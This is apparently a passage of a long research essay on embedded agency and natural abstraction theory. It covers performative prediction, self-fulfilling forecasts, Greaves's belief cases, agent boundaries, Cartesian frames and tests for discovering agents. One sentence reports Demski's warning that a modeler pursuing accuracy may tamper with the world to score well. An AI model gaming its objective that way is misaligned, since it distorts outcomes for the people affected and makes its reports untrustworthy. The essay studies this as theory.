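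This is close to what Wentworth wanted from a randomizing map, but it doesn't meet his requirement that a theory of abstraction be computable, without oracles or proofs that something exists but can't be constructed. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) narrows the gap by showing that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when they have. The paper concedes that its critical assumption, that all the players use the same oracle, is hard to justify. Abram Demski, replying to Wentworth, also doubted that the oracle's randomness is the same kind of thing as ordinary uncertainty. The oracle answers at random because any definite answer would refute itself, whereas a driver is uncertain about an accident because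 she lacks information.

### Retraining on the data one has changed

A machine learning model can change its own data too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Its framework replaces the single number p with a model's parameters θ. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point Z.

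"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two standards for a model that changes the data it is judged on. A model θ\* is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ\*), the data that θ\* itself produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model θ has a lower expected loss on its own data, D(θ), than θ\* has on D(θ\*).

These standards can conflict even in a simple case. Perdomo and colleagues consider a coin whose bias depends on a visible label X, which is 1 or −1, and on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's forecast for the chance of heads is 0.5 + θX and the actual chance is 0.5 + 0.1X + 0.2θX.

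| Model | θ | Announced chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The optimal model outputs the wrong probability but still has the smaller error, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

In practice, developers who notice that their data have shifted usually retrain the model on the new data, then retrain it again when the data shift again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique stable model if

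ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce are at most εd apart, measured by the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if they were piles of earth. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so if this factor is below 1, repeated retraining brings all starting models toward the same point.

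For a forecast of a single probability judged by squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The response f(p) = 1 − p has ε = 1, on the boundary, and retraining from 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever without reaching the fixed point. With the slightly weaker response f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, it moves from 0.9 to 0.18, 0.76 and 0.30, and eventually settles at 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions is dropped.

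*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, says the field that grew out of this work aims to find algorithms whose models do well on the data those models induce. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), most of the later papers have looked for stable models because finding optimal ones requires much stricter assumptions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which stable models can be arbitrarily worse than optimal ones, and another in which the methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest loss.

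Perdomo and colleagues also note that D(θ) can be understood as the result of an intervention, do(θ), in an underlying causal graph. The model is therefore a node in the graph, like Wentworth's embedded maps, but someone outside the graph sets θ and decides when to retrain. Their framework also takes as given what the data consist of and which loss to minimize, so it doesn't explain which concepts a model would use.

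### When accuracy is the wrong target

Perdomo's 2025 paper gives a more extreme example of the conflict between being right on average and having low squared error. The probability of an event is 0.01 above any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 below any higher one. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number is right on average, but has a squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecaster who always announces 0 understates the probability by 0.01, but has a squared error of only 0.01 because the announcement makes the event very unlikely.

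Low error isn't a safe target either. Suppose depositors react to a published probability p that their bank will fail, and the actual probability becomes f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. This illustrative function has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. Forecasts of certain survival and certain failure would both come true with zero error, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

Demski argued in his reply to Wentworth that a significant part of a map's value comes from its effects on the territory, so whoever chooses the map has to consider those effects to avoid catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies. He also warned that a modeler that pursues accuracy may have an incentive to tamper with the world to score well. He referred to the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who has studied cases where the truth depends on what someone believes.

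In one of her cases, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so any level of confidence x is accurate. His expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is zero if he is certain of either success or falling. In another case, an employee's boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so the employee's chance of promotion is 1 minus her confidence in it. This is the same function as the traffic response, f(p) = 1 − p, but the boss reacts to the employee's belief, which she can't simply keep to herself.

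Greaves's hardest case concerns Emily, who can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that the first child is there. If Emily believes what she sees, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. Her best forecast for each is then one half, which gives a total expected squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten are certain to come out. She can predict that perfectly, so her total error is 1, all of it from her false belief about the first child. Judged by total accuracy, she does better to deny what she plainly sees.

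Most people would say that Emily's evidence settles what she should believe about the child in front of her. Greaves found that a version of causal decision theory, applied to beliefs instead of actions, handled most of her cases well, but that no theory of this kind handled the hardest ones satisfactorily.

Natural abstraction theory avoids Emily's problem by assuming that the choice of summary doesn't affect what is being predicted. Its basic test of a summary compares two people's predictions of the same distant variable Y, one made from every detail and one from the summary alone. If Y depended on which summary they used, there would be no single Y for both people to predict.

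### A free choice as a natural latent

An action can affect the world without anyone's reading the actor's map or mind, and natural latents deal with this simpler kind of feedback quite well. The following example is constructed for illustration and doesn't come from Wentworth and Lorell. As before, Λ is the season, and N₁ and N₂ record whether it hailed in each of two towns. The cartographer now also makes a free choice R between recommending the highway and recommending the coast road, and the traffic in both towns shows which one she chose. All four variables are independent fair bits, and the observables are

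X₁ = (Λ, R, N₁) and X₂ = (Λ, R, N₂).

The season alone is no longer a natural latent. It is still redundant, but someone who knows only the season can infer the traffic in one town from the traffic in the other, so mediation fails by one bit. The pair (Λ, R) satisfies both conditions exactly. Either town reveals both the season and the recommendation, and once these are known, only the independent hail remains uncertain.

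How well this works depends on how clearly the choice shows up in each town:

| Where the choice R shows up | Error of Λ alone (bits) | Error of (Λ, R) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly in both towns | 1 (mediation) | 0 |
| Clearly in one, correctly 90% of the time in the other | 0.53 (mediation) | 0.47 (redundancy) |
| Only in one town | 0 | 1 (redundancy) |

A choice with clear effects in both towns becomes part of the natural latent, while a choice with effects in only one town is a local detail like the hail. The remembered hail in the earlier example destroyed the natural latent because the cartographer's memory shared details with only one town. When a choice falls between these two cases, neither candidate is a very good natural latent.

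So an outside observer can treat the modeler's action as one more shared variable. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, if Bob makes the same predictions about the two towns and has a latent that mediates between them, his latent must determine R, so he needs a concept for the recommendation even if he has never heard of the cartographer. The same is true if R was set by a coin flip rather than by her choice.

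It makes a difference to her while she is still deciding, because she has to supply the probability of each recommendation herself, which the calculation sets at one half. If she gives the highway a probability q, the mediation error of Λ alone is the entropy of her choice, which is 1 bit if q is 0.5, about 0.47 bits if q is 0.9, and zero if q is 1. Once she is certain what she will recommend, R is a constant for her, and the season alone is natural again. She no longer needs her own choice as a concept to explain the two towns, though Bob, who is still unsure, needs it as much as before. Her certainty also means she can't condition on the other recommendation to work out what would follow from it, as in the problem of the $5 and $10 bills.

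She could instead leave q out and consider two distributions, one for each intervention on R. The season is a natural latent in both, so she learns that it is worth tracking no matter what she recommends. To decide what to recommend, she would still have to compare the two distributions and know which results she prefers. The theory of natural latents doesn't cover that comparison.

### Predicting a choice while making it

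Philosophers disagree about whether she can have a q. According to the thesis that *deliberation crowds out prediction*, someone deciding between options shouldn't assign probabilities to her own choice. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are its best-known defenders.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) distinguishes a weak and a strong thesis about an agent who is deliberating. The weak thesis is that she must regard each option as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that she shouldn't assign any probability to taking a particular option.

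Levi argues for the strong thesis with a bet. Suppose the cartographer prefers to recommend the highway, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she does. She controls both the purchase and the recommendation, so she can buy the ticket for 99 cents, recommend the highway, and make a cent. The same reasoning applies to any price below a dollar. If her probability is the highest price she would pay, it is 1, and she is certain to recommend the highway. By the weak thesis, the coast road was then never an option. The same would be true of every inferior option in every decision, so the principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi avoids this by denying that she should have such probabilities. He considers them useless for deliberation if they can't be used to calculate expected values, though he doesn't claim that having them is incoherent.

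Spohn also holds that an agent's probabilities for her own choices are useless. To compare the two roads, she needs to know what would happen if she recommended each one. Neither calculation uses the probability that she will recommend the highway.

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz criticizes both arguments. As Levi reports his objection, being willing to buy the ticket and recommend the highway doesn't imply being willing to buy the ticket on its own. If she has any doubt whether she will follow through, she may sensibly refuse to pay a dollar for a ticket that can never pay more than a dollar. Levi replies that the bet comes with the choice, and that by assumption she controls both. If she has to consider the bet on its own, he says, she isn't deliberating about the road, and he doesn't object to her predicting what she will do.

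In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek tries to rebut many of the arguments for the thesis and suggests many uses for probabilities of one's own options. Katia Vavova answers in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that he is right about the flaws in some of these arguments but misses the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the related claim that outside observers can't always predict what an agent who is free to choose will do, even if they have full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't decide at random. An official who hears each prediction about himself and does the opposite would be one such agent.

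Levi's betting argument seems weaker than Spohn's, because the buyer controls whether the ticket pays off. The price she would pay may therefore measure her control over the result instead of her belief about it. Spohn's point is harder to avoid for a single choice, but it doesn't extend to a series of choices. If the cartographer has to decide today which road to survey and next month which one to recommend, the probability of next month's choice clearly matters today.

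The dispute matters for natural latents because both of their conditions are stated for a joint probability distribution. If the strong thesis is right, a modeler who is still choosing has no distribution over anything the choice affects, and it is unclear what mediation would mean for her. If the critics are right, she has a distribution, but it changes as she makes up her mind, and so does what counts as natural for her. Bob has neither problem because he doesn't decide R.

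### Agreement when Alice's model has effects

Agreement on Observables, the requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, seems modest if both have had plenty of time to watch the same world. But suppose that Alice publishes her predictions and people react. Write F(P) for the distribution of the observables that results when she publishes the distribution P. Bob watches without influencing anything and learns the actual distribution, so Pᴮ = F(Pᴬ). Agreement then requires

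Pᴬ = F(Pᴬ),

which is the forecaster's condition p = f(p) for whole distributions. (Alice and Bob could also agree by sharing a mistake, but then their agreement wouldn't come from having learned how the world behaves.)

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two cameras that both show whether the road is jammed. If drivers respond according to f(p) = 1 − p, Alice and Bob can agree only if she publishes 0.5. If she publishes 0.9, Bob learns that the real probability of a jam is 0.1, and she can't correct herself by copying him, because publishing 0.1 would raise it to 0.9. If the official responds with a jump at 0.5, no published probability lets them agree, and the theorem never applies to them. More data wouldn't help in either case.

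When there are several fixed points, Alice and Bob can agree in several ways, which don't all lead to the same concepts. Let X₁ and X₂ be two newspapers that report whether the bank failed, with the response f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. If Alice publishes 0.5, whether the bank fails is a natural latent with one bit of entropy, since either newspaper reveals it and it accounts for everything the two reports share. If she publishes 0 or 1, the result is certain, so the reports never vary and share no information for a latent to account for.

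Which of these happens can depend on her first forecast. If she publishes 0.6 and then keeps replacing her forecast with the observed failure rate at similar banks, it rises to 0.65, then 0.72, and eventually approaches 1. If she starts at 0.4, it approaches 0. Two towns with identical depositors can therefore end up with forecasts near 0 and 1 only because their first forecasts differed. This is a difficulty for the idea that the structure of the world determines which concepts modelers arrive at.

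A defender of the theory could rightly reply that the response f is also part of the world's structure, and that both towns could discover it and agree about it. This would give them a better concept than either certainty. But discovering f requires seeing what happens after many different forecasts, and a forecaster who has settled at 0 no longer publishes any others. She would have to publish other forecasts and risk a bank failure, or compare notes with the other town.

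By the standard used for the four senses, natural latents allow feedback from an action that is already one of the variables. They leave out feedback from the model itself, because Agreement on Observables assumes that Alice has already reached a fixed point. Performative prediction gives conditions for reaching one, but applying them requires specifying her model, her data, and the boundary between her and her readers.

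## Who draws the agent's boundary and chooses the variables

The theorems about Alice and Bob start with a set of observables that both agents already split in the same way. An embedded modeler, working from the inside standpoint, must choose the variables itself, group them into parts, and work out which ones describe the modeler. The grouping alone can determine whether a natural latent exists.

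Suppose, for illustration, that two towns each report the season and whether the price of wheat is high or low. The towns always agree with each other, and the season and the price are independent fair bits. There are several ways to group the four readings:

| Parts | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|
| One part for each town | Season and price together (2 bits) |
| One part for both seasons, one for both prices | Only a constant |
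| Four separate readings | None |

If each town is one part, either part reveals both facts, and the two facts explain everything the towns share. If the seasons form one part and the prices the other, the parts are independent and share nothing. With four separate readings, a latent that follows from a season alone and also from a price alone has to be a constant, but a constant doesn't explain why the two seasons agree. (Under the weaker form of redundancy, which only requires that any one reading can be left out, season and price together would be natural here too.)

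The joint distribution is the same in every row. Anyone with a map would group the readings by town, but a modeler that gets all season reports through one channel and all price reports through another, and doesn't yet know that towns exist, might well start with the second grouping.

### A box in a circuit or a flow through a fluid

The modeler's own boundary is harder to find than the towns' boundaries. Wentworth and Abram Demski compared their pictures of it in a comment thread. Wentworth imagines the universe as a computational circuit and draws the agent's boundary around one finite piece of it. That piece takes in information, does some calculation, and outputs a single decision that optimizes something. Demski replied that an agent is more like a flow through a fluid. A whirlpool, for example, keeps its shape while the water in it changes.

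Demski thought it unlikely that anything built like an agent would exist unless a learning process had led to it. He also pointed out that much of embedded agency is about continuity, such as whether an agent's successors keep its goals. Wentworth accepted that a full theory has to cover continuity. But he noted that long before anyone knew about evolution, people could tell that cats pursue goals, so people can apparently recognize an agent without knowing its history.

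The two pictures lead to different problems when an agent changes:

- An agent may grow. If the cartographer hires an assistant and buys better instruments, a box from last year excludes them. Someone can draw a bigger box, but nothing in the circuit marks it as the same agent.
- An agent may be copied. If two computers run the same program on the same input, there are two boxes, but neither can reach a decision that the other doesn't.
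- An agent may delegate. If the cartographer trains a successor and retires, a box around her final decision leaves out everything the successor does. A flow can include both of them, but it needs a rule for where it ends, since the successor may have had other teachers and may later abandon her methods.

Wentworth didn't treat the agent's boundary as sharp. On the input side, he said, an agent could begin at the eye, the photoreceptors or the optic nerve. On the output side he had a clearer criterion, that the agent includes anything it assumes it controls when it plans. A driver can therefore count her car as part of herself. By the same criterion, a program that knows about its copy should presumably count the copy's output as its own, even if the copy runs on another continent.

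Another commenter doubted that there was any fact about where an agent's boundary lies. They said that their bedroom, arranged to encourage reading and fresh air, felt more like "me optimising" than their startle reflex to a loud noise did. Wentworth suggested that a theory might treat a person as layers of small feedback controllers, each of them an agent.

His output criterion is the most promising part of the exchange for the inside standpoint, because the agent can apply it itself. But to do so, the agent needs a model of what it controls before it has a boundary.

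### One world, many boundaries

Garrabrant later developed a formalism in which the boundary is explicit. According to Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a *Cartesian frame* over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function

A × E → W,

which gives the world that results from each combination. This is a decision table with a row for each option, a column for each state, and a world in each cell.

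In an example that isn't theirs, the cartographer labels the heights on her map in meters or feet, and her assistant measures them in meters or feet. Nobody converts, so the map is right only if the units match. Fog makes it late. If the cartographer alone is the agent, her frame is:

| Her label | Assistant: meters, clear | Assistant: meters, fog | Assistant: feet, clear | Assistant: feet, fog |
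|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meters | right, on time | right, late | wrong, on time | wrong, late |
| Feet | wrong, on time | wrong, late | right, on time | right, late |

If the agent includes the assistant, the team has four options, and the environment has two states, clear and fog. The results are the same whether both people use meters or both use feet, so those two rows are duplicates. The two rows with different units are also duplicates. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as equivalent, which leaves the team with two options, "match" and "don't match".

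Both frames contain the same four worlds, but the team, unlike the cartographer, can guarantee a correct map. So the boundary affects what the agent can do, though neither frame misdescribes the world.

The formalism also has operations that move the boundary. *Externalizing* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, which turns the team's frame into the cartographer's. *Internalizing* does the reverse, and could represent an agent that grows. *Committing* removes rows, as when the cartographer promises to use only meters. Garrabrant and colleagues call the agent with the smaller role a *subagent* of the other. This relation covers both a team's members and an agent that has made a commitment.

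Copies are harder to fit into the frame, because every combination of a row and a column must lead to some world. If the assistant is an exact copy of the cartographer, there is no world in which she uses meters and the copy uses feet, so the copy's choice can't be a column. The frame can still have a column in which a copy exists and both do whatever the chosen row specifies.

The choice of variables also affects the frame. Suppose nobody cares whether the map is late, and we merge worlds that differ only in that. Fog then makes no difference, and the team's environment shrinks to a single column, as though the team determined everything. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example with a person who can ask for chocolate. If she likes apples and oranges equally, and worlds differ only in how much she enjoys her snack, four possible environments reduce to two, one with chocolate and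 one without.

A Cartesian frame still requires someone to list the worlds, the options and the states. It also assumes that the agent is formally separate from its environment and free to choose any row. Emmy, the embedded agent in *Embedded Agency*, is not in that position. A Cartesian frame gives her a row for each option, but doesn't explain how a physical part of W came to have options. The formalism also doesn't rank the frames. It shows how the cartographer's frame relates to her team's, but she would need something else to decide which one is hers.

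### Finding an agent by experiment

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that could pick out the agent. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Wentworth's investor passes, because she stops investing once her payout no longer depends on it.

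Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. They use p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, for which going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The other rows below show what happens when an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese:

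| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Once the mouse has had enough trials to learn about each change, it switches sides accordingly. Kenton and colleagues represent this by adding a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable. One holds the mouse's decision rule, one holds p and one holds q. Arrows run from p and q to the decision rule, because changing either number changes the rule.

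They can also separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position matters to it only as a way to get cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the model, yet the mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is likely to be. The procedure therefore labels the cheese as the goal and the left-or-right choice as the decision. Kenton and colleagues prove that it labels everything correctly if certain assumptions hold, including that agents choose optimally and that the experimenter can set every mechanism.

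By this test, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would keep doing what it did before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who had known about the rewired heater would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that when a trained AI system's policy no longer changes, the training process usually passes the test but the finished policy usually doesn't. This supports Demski's view that an agent's history should be taken into account. The result also depends on whether the variables include the design process, and someone has to decide that because the test doesn't determine which variables to include.

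Other omissions also change the answer. Leaving the cheese out of the model makes the mouse's position its goal, and leaving out the mouse's choice makes its position the decision. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their algorithm finds an agent when the model includes mechanism variables but none when it omits them, even though the two models are essentially the same. It replaces the yes-or-no test with a continuous measure defined on ordinary causal graphs.

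The test can also merge agents. When a human and a robot share a single goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent (the team, in the earlier example), which Kenton and colleagues count as an error. A program and its copy working for the same goal would presumably count as one agent too. That may be correct for the program and its copy, but the procedure doesn't distinguish their case from that of the human and the robot.

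The experimenter stands outside the system, sets the ice and the cheese, and watches what the mouse does. The mouse can learn how slippery the floor is, but it can't change the mechanisms of its world to find out whether it is an agent. A person could ask herself what she would do if the floor were different, but she would already need a self-model to predict the answer.

### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

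Many researchers specify the agent in advance. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated creatures, does this but concedes that a deeper account would need a way to determine which elements of a larger system make up the agent.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any judgment about whether a system is an agent depends on four prior commitments: where its boundary is, which causal variables show that it is the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. In an example they take from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may be part of a person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. On goals, they note that one could credit a rock with the aim of convincing every observer that it is a rock.

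Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and the question of how to choose a frame to later work. They make a good case that several boundaries are usually available, but it doesn't follow that the choice among them is arbitrary, as they claim. There are many ways to summarize a gas, and the central claim of natural abstraction theory is that some are far better than others. Proponents of the theory could reply that an agent's boundary may itself be a natural abstraction.

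Wentworth gave a version of this reply to a commenter who observed that a human is a fairly predictable system, but so is a human together with a phone, and so are slightly larger and smaller systems. Wentworth thought that structural criteria would rule out most of these candidates. His example was the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid by the average density and momentum in each small cell of space. Under certain approximations, one can predict the averages in any cell from the averages in neighboring cells and general properties of the fluid. Wentworth called this property *closure*. If one also tracked the skew of the particle speeds, predicting it might require still more statistics, and dropping some cells would make the predictions for the rest worse. Wentworth expected "human", understood as an agent with wants, to be natural in this way, and he didn't expect many close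 rivals.

Closure is a helpful criterion because it is defined without reference to an observer's interests. But it isn't sufficient, because a description of every particle is closed, and so, trivially, is an empty summary. Wentworth was still asking whether it was the right criterion. It also isn't obvious that a human is closed in this sense, since what a person does next depends on what she is about to read.

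In a 2026 proposal, an embedded agent divides the world into herself, everything outside her, and the dynamics that connect the two, such as observations and actions. Her model of the world includes a model of herself and of how she relates to the rest. Her goals are events that are likely according to this self-model, but only if she acts to bring them about.

This proposal is closer to the inside standpoint than a box that somebody else draws, and putting the dynamics in their own category avoids assigning every sensor and tool to one side. But its definition of goals is too broad. The cartographer expects her boots to wear out if she surveys the hills and to survive if she stays home, yet worn-out boots aren't her goal. The proposal is also circular, because one has to know what the agent is before one can say which partition it induces. It is a brief sketch that refers to other work for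 mathematical treatments of partitions, and it doesn't give the agent a method for finding its own partition.

One way to accept the circle is to let the agent's model partly create the agent's boundary. A commenter on a conversation between Wentworth and another researcher, Martín Soto, credited the neuroscientist Karl Friston and suggested that an agent is something that takes the *intentional stance* toward itself. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. A system that plans as if it had a firm boundary has a simpler world to model, and because it acts on the plan, the evidence it collects tends to confirm that there was a planner. The boundary would then be a fixed point, like an accurate forecast that takes its own effects into account, and as with the forecast about the bank, there could be more than one fixed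 point.

### Whether pressure depends on who is measuring

In a discussion with Wentworth about the choice of variables, Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns. It wouldn't be useful to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle.

Wentworth disagreed. To a very good approximation, a gas's pressure, volume and temperature summarize everything in its earlier state that helps predict its later state. The position of one particle is part of that later state, so the same summary is sufficient for predicting it. If someone cares only about a fine detail, such as the tenth most significant bit of the position, no observation improves on a guess, so she needs no abstraction.

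Soto replied that pressure carries no information about where a particular particle is. Learning the pressure doesn't help someone track that particle, so whether pressure is a useful summary must depend on what the person is tracking.

Wentworth answered that people can't choose what to track. What they can distinguish depends on their observations, which have limited precision. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that predicting a later position requires extremely precise data. If an error grows tenfold with each collision, measuring a molecule's position and velocity to 30 more decimal places lets us predict about 30 more collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times per second, so this extends the prediction by less than a hundred-millionth of a second.

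Soto then restated the position. An observer's senses let it track a certain set of distinctions, S, and it can choose only which of these to discard. A natural abstraction is a good summary relative to S, so an observer with different senses may have different natural abstractions. If one defines natural abstractions as summaries for a particular target, they may depend on goals too. Wentworth agreed.

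The two towns are a simple model of this. An observer who receives only the season reports finds that the season is a natural latent between the towns, while one who receives only the prices finds that the price is a natural latent. These latents are independent, and the translatability theorem doesn't apply because the two observers predict different observables.

Soto asked why this didn't worry Wentworth, who hoped to use natural abstractions to read the concepts inside an AI system. A system that developed a goal involving tiny molecular shapes might have concepts people couldn't recognize. Wentworth replied that some goals reward general intelligence. In a game whose winning conditions appear only near the end, for example, a player should gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. An agent in such a situation should learn many abstractions and be able to pick up new ones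 when it needs them. He thought people have this ability and that dangerous AI systems would have it too.

Soto put this in terms of S. People can't see infrared light, but they can build thermal cameras, and so extend S. Two agents that keep extending their sets should end up with similar ones. In the example of the towns, the observers would start reading each other's reports, and both would arrive at the season and the price together. Wentworth agreed again, though Soto said he would eventually like more quantitative arguments.

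A commenter objected that being able to learn any one abstraction doesn't mean being able to learn all of them. A new concept may depend on layers of other concepts that a limited agent doesn't have time to learn, and agents with different goals will learn different layers. Nothing in the conversation rules this out. The agents in Soto's story converge if they have enough time and their instruments reach far enough, but an embedded agent can't assume either.

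Another commenter defended the older intuition that the world itself makes some summaries more natural than others. They said that one could define a point in America with half the population on either side, but that it would make a poor basis for a science. They suggested that a summary might be natural if it is useful for predicting or controlling many other things. Soto replied that this depends on which other things are counted. If every possible way of dividing up the states of the world counts equally, then every summary helps to predict equally many others. He considered averaging over observers to avoid this problem, but noted that one would have to decide how to weight them.

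### Distance and scale

Wentworth has continued to claim that some abstractions exist independently of any observer. In 2025 he wrote that a gas's energy, volume and number of particles summarize the information useful for predicting its motion a short while later, and that this is a property of the gas, regardless of who observes it. This claim is compatible with his concession to Soto if every physically possible observer is so imprecise that the same summary is best for all of them. The calculation about collisions suggests that this is true of gases, but nobody has shown anything similar for most everyday concepts.

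He has also explained why observers in the same world may need different latents. The common features of cats are a natural latent over all the cats on Earth, while the genome of one cat is a natural latent over that cat's cells. The common features are spread over a much larger region, so they are more likely to matter to any given agent, unless the agent has reason to expect to be near that particular cat often. A commenter replied that what matters also depends on what the agent is. A mouse has to avoid the cat every time, and could do so without knowing much about what cats have in common.

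The theory accounts for the agent's location. Two agents can agree about every latent in the world and still use different ones because they live in different places or because they are different kinds of agents, such as a human and a mouse.

A longer critique from 2026, by a writer trained in physics and the philosophy of physics, argues that agents converge only relative to a scale. It accepts the theorems about natural latents, and disputes the further claim that the important concepts of any intelligent observer will be latents of this kind. It makes three main arguments:

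- The usual variables of thermodynamics depend on choices that the microscopic physics doesn't make. To calculate entropy in classical physics, for example, one has to divide a continuous space of states into cells, and the value depends on their size.
- Theories at different scales don't always fit together smoothly. Between the theory of light as rays and the theory of light as waves, there are patterns of bright fringes that need concepts from both.
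- Observation is physical. A thermometer takes heat from the bath it measures, and every instrument interacts with the world at some particular scale.

According to the critique, today's AI systems resemble each other because people trained them on human-made photographs, text and code. A system trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics, or only on cosmological data, might learn concepts that have no human counterpart.

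The point about entropy is weaker than it looks, because if the number of particles is fixed and the cells are small, changing the cells' size adds the same constant to the entropy of every state. The differences in entropy that thermodynamics relies on don't change. The choice of which large-scale variables to track is a better example, but there Wentworth can appeal to chaos again. The system trained on quantum simulations is a conjecture, and different concepts at different scales wouldn't by themselves contradict Wentworth, who already expects different latents over different regions. A chemist and an astronomer share little vocabulary, but each can learn the other's. The critique would be a serious problem for him if even an agent with access to both kinds of data couldn't combine the two sets of concepts. The fringes show that combining theories can require new concepts, but physicists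 found those concepts.

The claim about current AI systems is more persuasive, and it fits the mixed results of studies that compared neural networks.

### Depending on an observer and describing one

Even if natural abstractions depend on the observer, it doesn't follow that the theory includes an observer in the world it models. A star chart depends on where its user is, since different stars are visible from Ottawa and Sydney, but it shows only stars. Conversely, an anatomical drawing of an eye depicts part of an observer, yet the drawing is the same no matter who looks at it.

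Soto represents the observer as the set S. Changing S can change the natural latents, so they depend on the observer. But S only determines which variables are in the problem. Once S is fixed, the calculation is about towns or gases, and it would be the same if S described a row of unattended instruments. So even if Soto and the 2026 critique are both right, the theory could still leave the modeling agent out of the world it models.

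Still, the conversation adds to the inside standpoint the idea that a modeler's body has already chosen its first variables. The cartographer, for example, never decided to see visible light instead of infrared. But her senses don't sort what she sees. Her hand, her notebook and the hill all appear in the same field of view, and she has to discover that she can move her hand at will, that the notebook holds her past measurements, and that the hill will stay where it is.

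The translatability theorem starts after she has finished sorting, so by the standard used for the four senses, natural abstraction theory leaves out the inside standpoint. In the discussion, Soto's story about the thermal camera comes closest to including it. In the story, an agent learns that its senses are limited and acts to extend them. This requires a model that contains both its senses and the things they detect, and neither Soto nor Wentworth said how the agent would get one.

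## The argument for solving the case without self-reference first

Wentworth has an answer to the complaint that his theorems leave the modeler out. He argued early on that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, and that once someone solves abstraction, the solutions to the rest will probably "just drop out naturally". He presented this as an intuition and didn't claim to prove it. His argument has four premises:

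- An agent's map is smaller than the world that contains the agent, so the agent has to discard information and still predict well, which is what abstraction means.
- What makes a self-referential map good should follow from what makes an ordinary map good.
- A theory of embedded decisions needs abstraction between causal models, but a theory of abstraction doesn't need a theory of decisions.
- Theories of self-improvement and of an agent's parts build on the theory of abstraction.

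Wentworth split the work into two levels. Level one is a theory of abstraction between causal models, which covers the processes that make maps and also maps that contain a copy of themselves. At level two, the agent asks what would happen if it changed its own way of making maps. So he meant the basic theory to include self-reference, but wanted to deal with ordinary maps first.

### Small maps

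The first premise follows from counting bits, with one exception that Wentworth pointed out. A territory with enough symmetry, such as a wallpaper pattern that repeats one tile forever, can have a short, perfect description. He didn't expect the streets of New York to have one at the level of atoms.

The premise raises several questions that don't involve self-reference. Which questions can a given map answer? Which questions about a territory could any small map answer? How much can a map leave out and still answer a certain class of questions? And how can someone combine maps that keep different details? A builder, for example, needs both a street map and a map of the water mains to know where to dig.

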